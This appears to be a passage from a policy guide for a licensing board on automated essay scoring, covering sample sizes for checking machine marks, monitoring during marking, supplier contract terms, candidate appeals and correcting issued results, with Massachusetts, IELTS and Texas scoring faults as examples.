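Massachusetts did have checks on its scoring engine. According to the state education department's page *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the engine gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and people rescore 10% of the essays. In grade 10, a person also scores every essay. If the engine cannot score an essay, a person does, but this doesn't help when the engine wrongly gives a good essay a zero.

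The 10% check was large enough to find the fault. If it covered a random tenth of the essays, it would have included about 140 of the 1,400 faulty ones, and the chance of it including none was almost zero. People probably gave those essays different scores from the engine's, and nobody saw anything unusual in that. Suppose people and the engine normally differ on 30% of essays. Among 75,000 checked essays, that makes 22,500 differences, and another 140 would raise the rate to 30.2% at most.

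Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking one essay in ten may not be enough for high-stakes results. Checking more would have corrected more scores, but the state could probably have detected the fault by looking only at the largest gaps between first and second scores. Very few essays should go from 0 to 6 when a second marker reads them, so even a handful of gaps that large deserves an investigation.

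### How many scores to check

Suppose a fault affects a share *f* of scores, and the licensing board checks *n* scores chosen at random. The chance that the check includes no faulty score is

(1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Share of scores affected | Chance that 50 checks miss it | Chance that 300 checks miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 61% | 5% | 300 |
| 0.19%, as in Massachusetts | 91% | 57% | 1,600 |
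| 0.05% | 98% | 86% | 6,000 |

Dividing 3 by the share affected is a quick way to get the last column. All these figures assume that the checker recognises any faulty score they see.

A fault confined to one group can easily fall in the bottom row. Suppose 200 of the board's 20,000 candidates use dictation software, and the engine mishandles its punctuation, giving ten of those candidates the wrong result. That is 5% of the group but only 0.05% of all candidates. A random check of 300 essays will include about three from the group and will probably miss the fault. If the board checks 60 essays from the group instead, the chance of missing it falls to about 3%.

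The same applies to questions. If a test has 40 written questions and the engine mis-scores 20% of the answers to one of them, only 0.5% of all answers are affected. A random check of 300 answers has a 22% chance of missing the fault, and even if it finds one or two wrong scores, reviewers may not realise they share a cause. The board should therefore draw a separate sample for each question and for each group it has reason to worry about. The Texas Education Agency applied its criteria to each question separately in 2024.

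### What to watch while the engine is marking

A much simpler marking system made errors for two years because nobody was checking it properly. IELTS, an English test that universities and immigration authorities rely on, marks its on-screen listening and reading answers against a fixed key, without machine learning. From August 2023 to September 2025, faults in the data passing between the test platform and the marking system put some answer keys in the wrong order and caused some correct answers containing accents to score zero. Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) records wrong marks in 93,865 of about 7.8 million tests, or 1.2%.

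If the faults were spread evenly, a person re-marking 300 random tests by hand would have had a 97% chance of coming across at least one. Cambridge English, which runs the test, found the problem only while updating its error-monitoring system. Ofqual fined it £875,000, partly for inadequate monitoring. Cambridge English had given assurances about its marking systems and answer keys in 2020, after earlier failures.

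The board can watch five things during marking. The limits in the table are suggestions for this exam.

| What to watch | What it can reveal | When to hold the results |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of essays that the engine marks again every morning | An unannounced new version, or a fault between systems | Marks move by more than they did in repeated runs before launch |
| Each day's average mark, pass rate and number of zeros | A sudden shift | The average moves by two marks, or zeros double |
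| Errors in the random sample | A rise in the engine's error rate | More than 44 confirmed errors among 1,400 high-confidence essays |
| The largest gaps between human and machine marks | A rare but serious fault | Two large gaps turn out to have the same cause |
| The average gap for each group | A new bias | It has grown by two marks, and by more than its margin of error |

The fixed set takes no examiner time. It should enter through the same platform as candidates' essays, because a test that fed answers straight into the IELTS marking system would have missed the fault. It should also contain awkward cases, such as foreign accents, dictated text and a very short essay that deserves to pass.

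Daily averages can shift because stronger candidates registered early. The board can rule this out by shuffling the essays before marking. If marks have a standard deviation of 12, the average of 1,000 shuffled essays will vary by only about 0.4 from day to day, so a shift of two marks is very unlikely to be chance. The average would not reveal a fault like the one in Massachusetts, though, because such a rare error would change it by only a few hundredths of a mark.

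If the 2% error rate from the board's trials holds, the count will exceed 44 by chance in roughly one exam in 600. If the true rate had doubled to 4%, the count would exceed 44 about 94% of the time. The board should set these limits when it tests the engine before launch, because people will be tempted to dismiss a bad result as chance once 19,000 essays have been scored.

Marking can continue while the board holds the results. Examiners can read the suspicious essays while the engine marks the rest, provided no candidate receives a result until the board knows the cause.

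### Contract terms for incidents, new versions and rollback

The supplier often sees a fault first, so the board needs a contract that requires the supplier to report it. Under terms Rupp proposes, the supplier must report in writing any AI incident that may materially affect scores, including its scope, suspected causes and temporary remedies. If differences between groups exceed an agreed limit, the supplier must report this within a set number of days and propose a remedy, which may include switching the system off.

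Rupp defines an incident as a material departure from an AI component's documented design or expected performance, and says that routines that merely automate a task are generally not AI. The guide treats automated scoring as AI, but a supplier could still argue that the clause does not cover a fault in the software that delivers the essays. The board would do better to define an incident as any event that may have given a candidate a wrong score, flag or report, whatever software caused it.

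The state must consent in writing to fundamental changes and to a change in where the supplier runs the model. The board can also ask for a parallel run, in which the old and new versions mark the same essays. Comparing the two versions' average marks is not enough. If the new version changes 300 of 20,000 results, examiners can read those 300 in 50 hours and find out which version was right more often.

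The supplier has to document how it would roll the engine back to an earlier version and how it would keep scores comparable from one year to the next. Rollback is possible only if the old version still runs, which is uncertain when the engine depends on another company's model. Rupp therefore asks for contingency plans in case such a model changes or disappears.

Some of these terms are too slow for an exam that is marked in a few weeks. Monitoring summaries are due at least once a year, and under one clause the supplier suspends an unacceptable component "on a mutually agreed schedule". A board should be able to stop the engine the same day without anyone's agreement. It should also book examiners in advance to mark the essays if the engine is stopped, because without them it will be very reluctant to stop it.

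### What a candidate needs in order to appeal

The result notice should state whether a person read the candidate's essay, because she cannot question a machine's mark if she doesn't know a machine gave it. She also needs the essay, the mark scheme and her marks on each criterion so that she can point to something the marker missed. Rupp wants suppliers to explain individual scores where technically feasible, and to give appeal investigators a log of the engine's version and the routing decision. The log is more reliable evidence of what happened than the explanation.

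The legal right to human intervention gives candidates little protection if the person only looks over the engine's output. On appeal, an examiner should mark the essay afresh, without seeing the first mark or knowing that the candidate has appealed.

The fresh mark is also uncertain, so an appeal gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck. In the earlier example, a candidate whose essay deserves 58 has a 31% chance of passing on the engine's mark. If she can appeal when she fails, and a fresh mark of 60 or more is enough, her overall chance rises to about 55%. Averaging the two marks reduces it to 41%. But averaging also raises the chance that a candidate who deserves 62 will fail, from 11% if the fresh mark replaces the engine's to 17%. The board has to decide whether it is worse to pass a candidate who deserves to fail or to fail one who deserves to pass, and should apply the same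 rule to everyone.

An appeal also has to finish while the decision is still useful. If 1,000 candidates appeal, re-marking takes about 167 hours, or one working day for the 24 examiners, so it should not take months. If the registration deadline for the next exam comes first, the board can let candidates register provisionally and refund those whose appeals succeed.

The time allowed for an appeal also matters. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gave districts from 6 to 11 August, four working days in the school holidays, to report discrepancies in preliminary student results. Districts may also have had an earlier opportunity, because Lowell's report came in mid-July, which Crocker-Roberge described as within the discrepancy period.

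### Why appeals are a poor way to find errors

Suppose half of the engine's 1,280 wrong results are passes that should have been fails. None of those 640 candidates will appeal. If one in five of the 640 wrongly failed candidates appeals, the board will hear about 128 errors, a tenth of the total, mixed in with appeals from people who deserved to fail.

The errors that appeals reveal can mislead the board about which group is most affected. For example, the engine might wrongly fail 100 trainees at large firms, which encourage appeals and pay the fee, and 200 candidates who are studying alone. If 30% of the trainees and 5% of the others appeal, the board will correct 30 results for the trainees and 10 for the others. Its records will then show three times as many errors among the trainees, although the engine wrongly failed twice as many of the others.

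The number of appeals depends heavily on who knows they can appeal. Requests to rescore written answers on Texas's spring reading tests grew more than twentyfold in two years, and the error rate is unlikely to have grown as much. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that such requests had been rare, and that superintendents learned about them from each other and from news coverage.

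IELTS candidates could ask for an enquiry into their results throughout the two years of faulty marking, but their enquiries did not expose the fault. Cambridge English later refunded those who had asked for an enquiry over a wrong result. In Texas, the faulty scoring of short typed answers came to light in an annual review that did not depend on complaints. Content experts rescored the answers as part of that review, The Texas Tribune reported.

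A single appeal can still help find other errors. After an essay goes from 0 to 6, somebody should ask what else could have the same fault. In Massachusetts, a search that began with three essays led to 1,400. The board could require such a search whenever an appeal changes a mark by more than 15 points, even if the candidate's result has already been corrected.

### Academic judgement at English universities

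English universities have a protection against appeals that a licensing board may lack. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints, cannot consider the parts of a complaint that concern academic judgement. Courts have long taken a similar view. A student can argue that the university broke its own procedures, but not that an essay deserved a higher mark.

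Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking could weaken this protection. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and a decision does not qualify just because an academic made it. Dickinson infers that the protection depends on an expert having read the work and formed a view. The OIA can look into who or what decided the mark, because that is a question of fact.

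Universities usually reply that a lecturer checks and approves the AI's mark, so the judgement is still the lecturer's. Dickinson answers with the evidence on anchoring, including the experiment with Greek teachers. He also quotes Ofqual's working paper, which says there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every response. He argues that the university saves money only if the lecturer does not redo the thinking, and that the mark is then no longer the lecturer's judgement.

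This argument is persuasive when a lecturer approves marks in bulk, but it doesn't apply to every use of AI. If the lecturer marks first and the software only flags a large difference for a second reader, an expert has judged every essay and the university has a record to prove it. Losing the protection would also matter less than the title suggests. If the OIA found that nobody had judged the work, the natural remedy would be for an academic to mark it, not for the OIA to choose a mark.

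The case Dickinson describes did not really test the dispute. An MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA thought it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than an AI detector's result. A university that openly uses AI could not make the same denial and would have to show what the marker did and when.

Even with good human review, it becomes harder to maintain that an expert's opinion is *essential* as the software improves. If a university tells students that its AI marks as accurately as its lecturers, a student may quote this claim in a complaint.

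### Correcting results already issued

When the board discovers a fault after releasing results, it first has to find everyone affected. IELTS had an answer key, so software could mark the old tests again. Essays have no key, so the board needs a log of the engine version, question and time for each one. Without that log, examiners may have to read all 20,000 essays instead of re-marking only those the faulty version handled.

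It is harder to decide whether to correct marks that were too high. Correcting the IELTS marks changed 21,717 overall results, raising 20,602 and lowering 1,115. Cambridge English first proposed to raise every result that was too low, but to lower results only where leaving them alone would do more harm than good. Ofqual replied that the default is to correct every affected result, to protect the accuracy and integrity of the qualification. After talking to immigration authorities, universities and licensing organisations, Cambridge English agreed to correct them all.

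Candidates learned of the errors in November and December 2025, two to three months after the discovery and more than two years after the earliest tests. Everyone affected could choose a refund or a free resit, whether the correction raised or lowered their result. IELTS's *Ofqual enforcement action* (2026) reports 26,246 refunds and 1,145 resits. Nineteen people complained of a missed opportunity, and Ofqual's notice records that two of them had their complaints upheld and received compensation. Ofqual saw no evidence of material harm from other organisations relying on the wrong results, but it warned that nobody could fully verify how many had done so.

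The same choice is harder for a licensing board, because someone it wrongly passed may already be advising clients. Leaving the result alone puts those clients at risk, while cancelling it could end the career of someone who did nothing wrong. The board should give considerable weight to the size of the error. Given how much examiners disagree, a corrected mark of 59 is weak evidence that a practitioner is unsafe, and a free resit within a few months would be proportionate. If the corrected mark is 35, the board has reason to require supervision until the practitioner passes. The board should immediately license anyone it wrongly failed.
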